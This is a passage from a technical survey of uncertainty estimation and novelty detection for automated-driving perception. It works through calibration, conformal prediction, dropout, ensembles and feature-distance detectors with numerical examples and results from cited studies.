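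A segmentation network scores every pixel, including those of a pedestrian it mistakes for road. If its confidence in "road" is low there, a threshold can catch the error. For a detector, the safety case needs a direct measurement of misses. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, UL 4600 requires evidence on perception performance to include at least the false negative and false positive rates.

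### High confidence far from the training data

G3 depends on scores being low for unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network can give such inputs scores arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. Within that region each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and for almost every x one logit grows faster than the others. Its lead increases without limit, so its softmax score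 approaches 1.

Suppose two classes have logits 2α + 1 and α + 5. At α = 1 the second class has the larger logit. At α = 10 the logits are 21 and 15, and the confidence in the first class is 0.998. Temperature scaling with T = 2 reduces this to 0.95, but at α = 20 the scaled confidence is above 0.999, so temperature scaling only shifts the high confidence to larger values of α.

Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Many current detectors also use attention layers or activation functions that the theorem does not cover. The paper's experiments are therefore more relevant to driving than its proof. When the researchers scaled up random noise and clipped it to the valid pixel range, ordinarily trained networks gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above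 95%.

They also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on other images. Its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 83% on noise, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other classes of object. After they retrained it to give low confidence on noise, the average fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100. The retraining thus failed on the unfamiliar images most like CIFAR-10, and an unfamiliar vehicle in an ordinary street is closer to that case than to noise.

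The best evidence that confidence scores can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones comes from Oksuz and colleagues. They measured an image's uncertainty by averaging 1 − p over its three most confident boxes, where p is a box's confidence score. For two detectors trained on driving data, an unfamiliar image had a higher uncertainty than a familiar one in about 97% of random pairs. They attribute this to training on up to a thousand times as many background patches as objects, which teaches a detector to give low scores to things it does not recognise. But none of their 110,000 unfamiliar images, which included wildlife photographs and house numbers, contained any object from the training classes. A street with three clearly visible cars and one unknown obstacle would get a low uncertainty, because the cars would supply the three most confident boxes.

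### Calibration after a shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration on altered images. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the median calibration error across the distorted sets from 12.7% to 4.9%, but the error was still at least 18% on the worst quarter of the sets. On ImageNet, it reduced the median from 10.2% to 7.2%. Even with temperature scaling, the error grew with the strength of the distortion. Ensembles of several networks generally did better. These were 2019 classifiers working on photographs of single objects, so the figures do not apply to a modern road detector.

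A detector calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another. Kuzucu and colleagues took a detector trained on COCO, with a D-ECE of 12.8%, and adjusted its scores by isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw score to observed precision. Fitting this function on COCO's validation images reduced the error on COCO test images to 1.3%, but fitting it on Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs, raised the error to 14.2%. According to Taylor and colleagues, the same group found that isotonic regression reduced a position-aware calibration error on artificially fogged street scenes from 18.5% to 10.0%, although the boxes remained less accurate than in clear weather.

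In a newer measurement from November 2026, Taylor and colleagues left YOLOv8x unchanged and trained a second model to estimate the probability that each of its boxes shows a real object, using the box's score, size and position and other detector outputs. They fitted this model on 21,831 labelled frames from BDD100K. On 8,090 other BDD100K frames, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But on DAWN's fog images, boxes it gave a probability near 9% were real 17% of the time.

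In this case the probabilities were too low, the reverse of the fog example above. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, reports that a shift can make scores too high or too low, and that the error may vary with the object's class and size. Developers therefore cannot correct it by lowering all the scores.

Probabilities that are too low are dangerous because the software uses them to decide which boxes to keep. Taylor and colleagues let the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that is real with probability p adds 1 − p false alarms on average, while dropping it adds p misses, which are as bad as λp false alarms. The software should therefore keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. If the stated probabilities in fog are about half the true ones, the software drops many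 boxes that it should keep under the user's chosen λ, and some of them are vehicles or people.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing thresholds that comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a classifier, developers set aside n labelled images and compute 1 − p for each, where p is the probability the network gave to the right label. They choose a permitted error rate α and take the value q at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when they sort the results from smallest to largest. With 99 images and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest. For a new image, the software outputs every label for which 1 − p is at most q. The output is then a set, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and the guarantee is that

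P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. The proof doesn't require the network to be accurate or calibrated. A poor network produces large sets, which a monitor could treat as a warning.

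Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error, including missed objects. Taylor and colleagues use it to set the score above which the software keeps a box. For each candidate threshold τ they compute R(τ), the average share of objects per image with no matching box above τ, and choose the highest τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra term 1/(n + 1) is a margin for small calibration sets. With 128 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 20%, R(τ) must be at most 19.4%. If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the expected share of missed objects is then at most 20%.

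This partly solves the missing-box problem, because the developers count misses against labels during calibration. It cannot guarantee a miss rate below 11–18%, because YOLOv8x produces no box at any score for that share of objects. Other conformal methods for detectors guarantee less. Taylor and colleagues describe one that guarantees box positions only for objects the detector has found. Another, for railway signals, enlarges boxes until they cover the signal, which does not help when an image has no boxes. Two of the three detectors in that study could not meet its target. A reviewer who reads "90% coverage" in a safety case should therefore check whether missed objects count against it.

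The guarantee still holds only on average. When Taylor and colleagues calibrated one threshold for all of DAWN's weather conditions, with a permitted miss rate of 20%, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. The calibration set included fog images, but easier conditions offset them in the average. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow brought the miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4% in each, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

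A 20% miss rate resembles goal G2 in the crossing example, which allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in one frame out of five. But the conformal figure averages over all labelled objects in an image, so good results on nearby cars can hide bad results on distant pedestrians. The figure also does not limit how many frames in a row the detector may miss the same person.

A real shift breaks exchangeability. A threshold that Taylor and colleagues calibrated on clear days in BDD100K missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, above the permitted 20%. Recalibrating on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. No planner could act on that many false objects, so the restored guarantee is useless for driving.

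One way to handle distribution shift is to calibrate separately for each condition, as in these experiments. The car must then detect which condition it is in, and the weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues built from camera images alone did not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. A related method includes the groups in the calibration and controls the error within each group, but it still assumes exchangeable data.

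A different repair gives more weight to the calibration images that most resemble the current one. In a test on artificial data with sudden changes, which Taylor and colleagues cite, weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6% against a limit of 20%. The formal guarantee weakens as the total variation distance grows, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. In practice nobody knows this distance, so developers choose the weights by judgement. For an input that nobody foresaw, which is the case G3 has to cover, developers have neither a calibration group nor a sound basis for the weights.

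## Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

A network may mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one with a score near 1, and a threshold on that score will then miss the error. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles instead produce several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. The reasoning is that many settings of a network's weights fit the training images about equally well. These settings give similar predictions on familiar images, but nothing in training makes them agree on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement should therefore indicate epistemic uncertainty, which a single score does not separate from noise in the data.

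### Repeated passes with dropout left on

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Developers train the network with dropout as usual.
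2. For each new image, the software runs the network T times, with a fresh random selection of units set to zero each time.
3. The average of the T outputs is the answer, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani showed mathematically that training with dropout is an approximate form of Bayesian inference. For a numerical output such as a distance, the total variance is the variance across the T passes plus a constant for noise in the data. The method requires no change to a network already trained with dropout.

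In one demonstration, networks were trained on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, then used to predict a value far beyond the end of the record. With dropout switched off, the network confidently predicted an implausible value. Leaving dropout on did not make the prediction plausible, but it produced a large spread of predictions, which signals that the result is unreliable.

### Several separately trained networks

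In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several complete networks instead, five by default. All members have the same architecture and train on the whole dataset, but each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Training can also include slightly altered images, with each alteration chosen to increase the network's error.

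Bagging, in which each ensemble member trains on its own random sample of the data, made the results worse. Each sample contained only about 63% of the distinct images. Training members on different data makes their errors less alike but also makes each member weaker, which is a problem for anyone who wants the members to fail independently.

### From several answers to one score

For classification, the software can compute three quantities from the members' predictions. Here p_m is the class probabilities from member m (or from pass m, with dropout), p̄ is their average over all M members or passes, and H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k is the entropy.

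- Predictive entropy is H(p̄).
- Mean member entropy is (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).
- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the mean member entropy.

Researchers usually interpret predictive entropy as total uncertainty, the mean entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. With natural logarithms, all three are measured in nats, and with two classes none can exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

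Suppose five members have to decide whether a patch of the image shows clear road or an obstacle.

| Probability of "clear road" from each member | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

When three ensemble members output 0.9 and two output 0.1, each prediction is fairly confident but they conflict, and the mutual information is about 0.36 nats. When all five output 0.5, the predictions agree and each indicates that the patch is ambiguous, as might happen with a distant object only a few pixels wide. Predictive entropy is almost the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

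The last row could represent a patch showing a mattress in the lane, where no member's training data included a mattress. All five members classify the patch as clear road. The mutual information is zero and the predictive entropy is low, so a monitor using either would not raise a flag. If the car then drives into the mattress, this is a silent failure.

For box positions, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose five members place the left edge of a box at pixels 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, and each reports a variance of 4. The total variance is 6, which is the average reported variance of 4 plus the variance of 2 between the members' positions. The 2 is the epistemic part because it comes from the members' disagreement.

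*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which tests stop-sign detection, uses a simpler score, the standard deviation of the ensemble members' probabilities, as a "heuristic surrogate" for their unknown uncertainties. This standard deviation is 0.39 in the first row of the table and zero in the other two.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also harder to separate in practice than the formulas suggest. Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) write in *OCCUQ* that the two often cannot be disentangled. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh built the first benchmark of whether different estimators separate them.

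### Whether dropout measures missing knowledge

In 2016 Ian Osband objected that the spread across dropout passes need not shrink as the training data grows, although epistemic uncertainty should.

A network with a single weight shows the problem. It multiplies an input x by a weight w. Dropout sets the result to zero with probability r, and otherwise divides it by 1 − r to keep the average right. The variance of the output is then

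w²x² × r / (1 − r)

If w and x are both 1, the variance is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so more data improves the estimate of w but does not reduce the variance once w has settled. Under a full Bayesian treatment of w, the variance would fall as data accumulates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to the Bayesian answer has to depend on the training data. They find it more plausible to regard Monte Carlo dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights if developers set the dropout rate without reference to the data.

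"Concrete" dropout lets training adjust each layer's dropout rate along with the weights, by replacing the on-or-off choice for each unit with a smooth approximation. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) uses it in a network that predicts how a car's bumper beam deforms, because a rate set by hand can be too low, which makes the variance collapse, or too high, which makes the predictions worse. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found a similar trade-off on road scenes, where higher rates improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Its experiments used a rate of 0.1, the segmentation network's original rate.

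The spread across dropout passes can also vanish for reasons unrelated to how reliable the network's predictions are. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) found almost no variance across passes in VGG16, a large image classifier, on any of three datasets. Adding more dropout layers did not help. They suspect the network had learned so many redundant routes to the same answer that removing some made no difference. Developers who rely on dropout therefore have to show that the spread is larger when their network is wrong, and repeat the test if they change the architecture or the dropout rate.

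### Errors that all members share

Ensembles avoid the problem with the dropout rate, but their members can still all make the same mistake, as in the mattress example. The members fit the training images differently because they start from different weights, but they share the same images, label classes and labelling errors. If the dataset contains no mattresses, none of the five members has been trained on one.

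Ulmer and Cinà's *Know Your Limits* (2021) explains theoretically why many uncertainty techniques miss unfamiliar inputs. The explanation relies on the same mechanism as Hein and colleagues' result that ReLU networks can be highly confident far from their training data. When every ensemble member gives its top class a score close to 1, the members can disagree only about which class that is. If five members chose between two classes by independent coin tosses, they would still all agree one time in 16. Members trained on the same images are not independent, so they may agree much more often.

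*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits an input, whereas a monitor for unfamiliar inputs must detect whether any of them fits. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on the known classes can't be expected to detect this, and that no simple fix exists. A person on an electric scooter might split the ensemble members between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" and so trigger a flag, but only because the rider happens to fall between two known classes.

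Developers can try to reduce shared errors by training the members on different data. For example, the comparison ensemble in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* averages the outputs of a highway network and a city network. These networks share fewer gaps than five copies trained on one dataset, but they may raise false alarms by disagreeing on an ordinary city street, because one was trained mainly on highways.

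### Ensembles compared with a single larger network

A five-member ensemble has five times as many weights as one member, so some of its advantage may come from size. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) argues that a larger single network may match an ensemble. If so, disagreement among members adds less than it appears to, and a developer with spare computing power might do just as well with a larger detector.

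*Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026) also suggests that, for accuracy alone, there are better uses of computing power than ensembles. Averaging three networks raised mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes) by only 0.18 percentage points over the best single network, while the time for 84 images rose from 7.85 to 51.82 seconds. Running the single network on resized and mirrored copies of each image raised mean IoU by a full percentage point and took 16.77 seconds. The test did not measure how well disagreement between networks reveals errors, so it is evidence against using ensembles to improve perception but does not show whether they are useful as monitors.

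Ensembles often do better than a single network the size of one member when conditions change, as Ovadia and colleagues found for calibration on distorted photographs. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reports a newer one from driving, using segmentation networks trained on 3,420 images from the MUAD dataset and tested on images that included 1,668 out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Ensembles of four networks did better on most measures of OOD detection than the other methods, including Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, but they were less well calibrated than an ordinary single network. Neither result shows that an ensemble beats one network with the same total number of weights.

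### Two studies from 2020

Henne and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich made an early comparison of these techniques using measures close to what a safety case needs. They grouped a classifier's answers by whether each was right and whether its confidence was above a threshold. Their "remaining error rate" is the share of all answers that are both confident and wrong. If every wrong answer matters for safety, this is the rate of silent failures. Their "remaining accuracy rate" is the share of all answers that are both confident and right, which indicates how often the system can operate normally.

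One benchmark compared an ensemble of seven networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes and several single-pass methods on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The ensemble gave the best results overall. On CIFAR-10, flagging uncertain predictions could reduce the remaining error from almost 12% to 2%, but this left a remaining accuracy of 75%. The system would then flag about 23 of every 100 images, of which about 10 would be errors and 13 correct answers. A car that slowed down for every flag would therefore slow down more often for correct answers than for errors.

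On traffic signs, ordinary softmax scores did surprisingly well, although the other methods could reduce the remaining error further. Henne and colleagues attribute the softmax result to the network's small size, since the softmax scores of VGG16 were much less useful. All these figures come from whole-image classification on data like the training data, so they do not cover missed objects or unfamiliar ones.

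In *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) tested uncertainty methods on inputs for which the network had no correct answer. The methods caught some of these inputs with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but the paper concluded that current methods alone were not sufficient for reliable detection. The networks and images were small by today's standards, but tests on driving data in 2025 and 2026 point to the same conclusion.

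### Tests on driving perception in 2025 and 2026

Heidrich and colleagues studied 3D occupancy prediction, in which a network divides the space around the car into half-metre cubes and predicts what, if anything, fills each one. They trained on nuScenes, a dataset of city driving recorded with six cameras, and tested on its images with five kinds of corruption, such as snow, fog or a missing camera, at three strengths. They also corrupted the front camera alone.

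Their main measure is FPR95. The tester sets the threshold so that the monitor correctly classifies 95% of one group, such as the corrupted scenes, and then measures the share of the other group that it misclassifies. A monitor that scored scenes at random would have an FPR95 of 95%. Papers differ on which group they hold at 95%, so an FPR95 of 75% can mean that the monitor flags three-quarters of clean scenes or that it misses three-quarters of corrupted ones, and neither would be tolerable in a car.

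| Method | FPR95, whole scene corrupted | FPR95, front camera only | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax entropy | 95.1% | 94.3% | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 5 passes | 87.4% | 94.5% | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB |
| Ensemble of 5 | 74.9% | 94.2% | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB |
| Feature density, one pass | 56.4% | 93.6% | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB |

The ensemble clearly outperformed the single network and dropout when the whole scene was corrupted, but every method was close to chance when only the front camera was corrupted. The figures for the ensemble and dropout use predictive entropy, which does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. But Heidrich and colleagues also plotted the ensemble's mutual information in snow, and it separated snowy scenes from clean ones less clearly than their own feature density did.

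This test concerns whether a scene is corrupted, not whether the output is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions. *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* (2025), a project report published by the Austrian funding programme netidee, did this for YOLO11n, a small object detector. The project trained the detector on mostly clear-weather images from German and other European cities, then tested it on images with added fog or rain and on two other driving datasets.

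The simplest score, one minus the detector's own confidence, separated correct boxes from incorrect ones better than an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or evidential deep learning. The ensemble replicated only parts of the network, so an ensemble of five complete detectors might still do better. Even so, a developer who proposes a more elaborate score should first compare it with the detector's own confidence.

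Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a threshold chosen under one condition still works under another. They trained ensembles of four lidar-based car detectors on nuScenes and on KITTI, a German driving dataset. One of their scores is 1 minus the average overlap between the members' boxes, so it rises when the members disagree about a car's position. The other is 1 minus the members' average confidence, counting any member that finds nothing as zero. If three members give a box a confidence of 0.8 and the fourth finds nothing, this score is 0.4.

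The software discards boxes whose score exceeds the threshold. Patel and Jung chose each threshold so that, averaged over frames, wrong boxes made up no more than a fixed share of the boxes that remained. With a threshold chosen for a 10% limit, 9% of the remaining boxes were wrong in clear weather and 17% were wrong in rain.

A safety case that reports only AUROC, a common summary measure, would miss this problem. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, and it rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856. The uncertainty score separated wrong boxes from correct ones as well as before, but a larger share of the boxes was wrong (42% instead of 33%), and the wrong boxes were spread differently over the frames.

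Stricter thresholds removed too many correct boxes. Where a threshold carried over from another condition still met a 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. With the same threshold, a monitor that flagged boxes instead of discarding them would flag at least 71% of the correct ones.

These results depend on counting each frame as independent evidence, although neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. To show that a 1% limit holds, with at most a 5% chance of error, developers need at least 299 independent recordings in which no accepted box is wrong, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes. When the evidence was counted by recording instead of by frame, the data did not establish whether any threshold met the 1% limit under a new condition.

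Ensembles do not solve the problem of missed objects either. In this study, the software creates a combined box only if at least three of the four members find the object. On nuScenes, the combined boxes matched only 39.8% of the labelled cars, partly because the members had only about half the usual training and the count included cars at any distance. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument needs a separate target for missed objects.

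### Running cost in a vehicle

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) said that car perception relied on single networks because ensembles and Bayesian networks require more computation. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) raises the same objection, describing repeated passes and multiple models as computationally demanding for the small computers on board vehicles and robots.

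In the 2.11 seconds that Heidrich and colleagues measured, a car at 60 km/h travels about 35 metres. In the crossing example, where the car has to decide to stop when it is 50 metres away, it would be 15 metres from the crossing by the time the ensemble or the dropout passes finished. With the single network, it would have travelled 7 metres. A production system would be faster than the large research network they timed, but the ensemble or dropout would still take five times as long as a single network if the passes ran one after another.

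Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time and so take no longer than one, but this requires enough hardware in the car. An ensemble also has to store all its members, so its memory in the table is five times that of the single network. The differences are smaller for smaller detectors. On an ordinary processor without a graphics card, the netidee project measured 21 frames per second for plain YOLO11n, 16 for its partial ensemble and fewer than 7 for Monte Carlo dropout.

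Computing time matters less in the laboratory, where an ensemble can take minutes per image to find gaps in the training data. Hodge and colleagues similarly judge Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles suitable for verification but inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time.

### Cheaper substitutes

Some methods try to keep the benefits of an ensemble while sharing most of the computation between its members. Packed-Ensembles, which *Torch-Uncertainty* includes in its comparison, need only 25% of the weights of a full ensemble. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) offers a way to estimate uncertainty with less computation in DETR, a family of detectors built on attention layers. In distillation, one network learns to reproduce the range of outputs of a dropout network. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) mentions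 distillation as a way to make dropout fast enough for real-time use. Since these methods imitate an ensemble or a dropout network, they offer no obvious protection against errors that all its members share.

Other methods train a network to estimate its own uncertainty in a single pass. One of these, learned confidence, came second on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Henne and colleagues. It gives the network an extra output c between 0 and 1. Training mixes the network's answer with the correct one in the proportions c and 1 − c, and adds a penalty of −ln c to the loss. At c = 0.2, the correct answer makes up 80% of the mix but the penalty is 1.61, so a low c reduces the total loss only on images the network would otherwise get badly wrong.

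Evidential deep learning is now popular in this group. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class instead of a probability. With K classes, the total is S = Σ_k (e_k + 1), the probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S, and a common measure of uncertainty is K/S. Evidence of 18 for "clear road" and 0 for "obstacle" gives "clear road" a probability of 0.95, with an uncertainty of 0.1. Evidence of 9 for each gives a probability of 0.5 with the same low uncertainty, which represents a familiar but ambiguous patch. With no evidence for either, the probability is still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 1. In principle, a single forward pass can therefore distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

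*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) used such a network to control a simulated car, which drove more cautiously when the evidence was weak and efficiently when it was strong. This protects the car only if the evidence is weak when perception is wrong.

The main criticism is that the training labels give the correct class but no correct value for the amount of evidence. In the version that Henne and colleagues tested, training minimises a loss that includes the term p(1 − p)/(S + 1). This term falls as S grows, regardless of how many similar images the network has seen, so S does not measure relevant experience. Developers can add a penalty on excess evidence, but the weight they choose for it influences how uncertain the network appears. For an unfamiliar object, the network extrapolates the amount of evidence, which may be high.

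Evidential learning has had mixed test results. It did almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, but Henne and colleagues could not get it to work reasonably on traffic signs and left it out of that comparison. In the netidee tests it came close to plain confidence but did not beat it, and it ran at 19 frames per second on the ordinary processor.

Methods based on feature density instead measure how close an input's features in the network are to those of the training data. Heidrich and colleagues collected their network's feature vectors for the training set and fitted a Gaussian distribution to those of each class. At run time, the method treats an input as unfamiliar if its feature vector lies in a region of low density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to lidar. It presents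 this as an alternative to ensembles and dropout, whose usual score, predictive entropy, mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Feature density can identify unfamiliar inputs only if the network's features separate them from familiar ones. Training a network to classify does not require this separation, so the network may map a mattress and an empty lane to nearly the same vector. Heidrich and colleagues therefore constrained the last layers so that distances between features would better reflect distances between inputs. Their design includes skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Removing them raised the FPR95 from 56.4% to 76.1%, slightly worse than the five-member ensemble's.

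## Novelty detectors

Novelty detectors, such as the feature-density method that Heidrich and colleagues tested, score how much an input differs from the training data. Most of them reuse the perception network's own outputs or internal values, so they need little extra computation but can use only the information that the network retains about the image.

### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest detector is a threshold on the largest softmax probability. In their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the classifier assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95.

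The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = T ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Here T is a temperature, often 1, and the detector flags inputs with a low E. (Some papers reverse the sign.) For the logits 4, 2 and 1, E is 4.17 and the largest softmax probability is 0.84. If an unfamiliar object produces the logits 1, −1 and −2, the largest probability is still 0.84, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but E is only 1.17. The energy score can therefore pick out inputs whose logits are all low, but it fails when an unfamiliar object produces one large logit.

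ODIN keeps the softmax but divides the logits by a temperature and alters the image slightly in the direction that most increases the top score, on the theory that familiar images gain more from this alteration. With more than two classes, dividing the logits can change which of two images scores higher, so the temperature affects detection as well as calibration. In the clothing test, a temperature of 3 and a threshold of 0.6 filtered out many clothing pictures while keeping performance on digits. According to the tutorial, clothing was the only unfamiliar data tested.

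### Distance in feature space

Other detectors use the feature vector, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The best-known score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from each class's average, adjusted for how the features normally vary together.

1. Developers run the training images through the network and record their feature vectors.
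2. They compute the mean vector μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread around the means.
3. For a new feature vector v, the software computes D_c² = (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c) for every class.
4. The smallest D_c is the novelty score, and the detector flags the input if this score is above the threshold.

Suppose a network that distinguishes pedestrians from cars has only two features, one for an upright outline and one for legs. The pedestrian mean is (8, 8) and the car mean is (2, 3). Each feature has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, because objects with a more upright outline usually also show clearer legs. If an object's features differ from the pedestrian mean by a and b, then

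D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

| Object | Features | Ordinary distance from pedestrian mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to the camera | (10, 10) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Tall bollard | (10, 6) | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Person on an electric scooter | (8.5, 8.3) | 0.6 | 0.5 |

All three objects are much farther from the car mean than from the pedestrian mean, so the table gives their novelty scores. The close pedestrian and the bollard are equally far from the pedestrian mean in ordinary distance, and each of the bollard's features is within the normal range on its own. The bollard stands out only because it combines a very upright outline with weak evidence of legs.

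With a threshold of 3, the detector flags the bollard. If pedestrian features follow a Gaussian distribution, it also flags about 1% of pedestrians. If they don't, the developers can rely only on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but allows the detector to flag up to 22% of pedestrians. The 2023 tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality because nobody has shown that neuron values are Gaussian.

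Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid the Gaussian assumption. They store the training feature vectors and score a new vector by its distance to the closest one, or to the k-th closest. Suppose a feature of one class has values between 0 and 2 for standing adults and between 8 and 10 for seated ones, with a class mean of 5. A new value of 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, but its nearest neighbour is at least 3 away. The car has to store the training vectors and search them while driving, which takes memory and time.

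### New objects inside a known cluster

The scooter rider in the table has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, and under the Gaussian assumption about 87% of real pedestrians are farther from the mean, so no usable threshold would flag the rider. Wheels distinguish the rider from a pedestrian, but the network's features don't encode them because they weren't necessary for separating pedestrians from cars. If the network had a third, independent feature for wheels under a person, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for pedestrians, a rider scoring 4 on it would have a distance of 8. If the rider is treated as a pedestrian, the planner may predict walking pace and pull out in front of someone travelling at 20 km/h.

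Li and colleagues produced the same failure with real images. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs as novel. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

They also estimated how well any detector of this kind could do. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Developers of a real detector couldn't do this because they don't have the unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the harder unfamiliar datasets from the familiar images. Linear separation is only a proxy for the best possible detector, but the result suggests that the features lack much of the necessary information.

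Irrelevant features mixed in with the useful ones also weaken detection. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar dataset from familiar data, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others. Developers therefore can't choose the right features without knowing what the car will encounter.

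Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason for the loss. They prove that when all the training images come from one domain, such as one type of medical scan, ideal supervised training produces features with no information about the domain, because the domain doesn't help predict the label. In one of their tests, the FPR95 was 53% for handwritten digits. Practical networks may lose only part of this information. Still, a driving dataset recorded with one camera model in one country is close to a single domain, so the argument is also relevant to detecting covariate shift.

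### Reconstruction error

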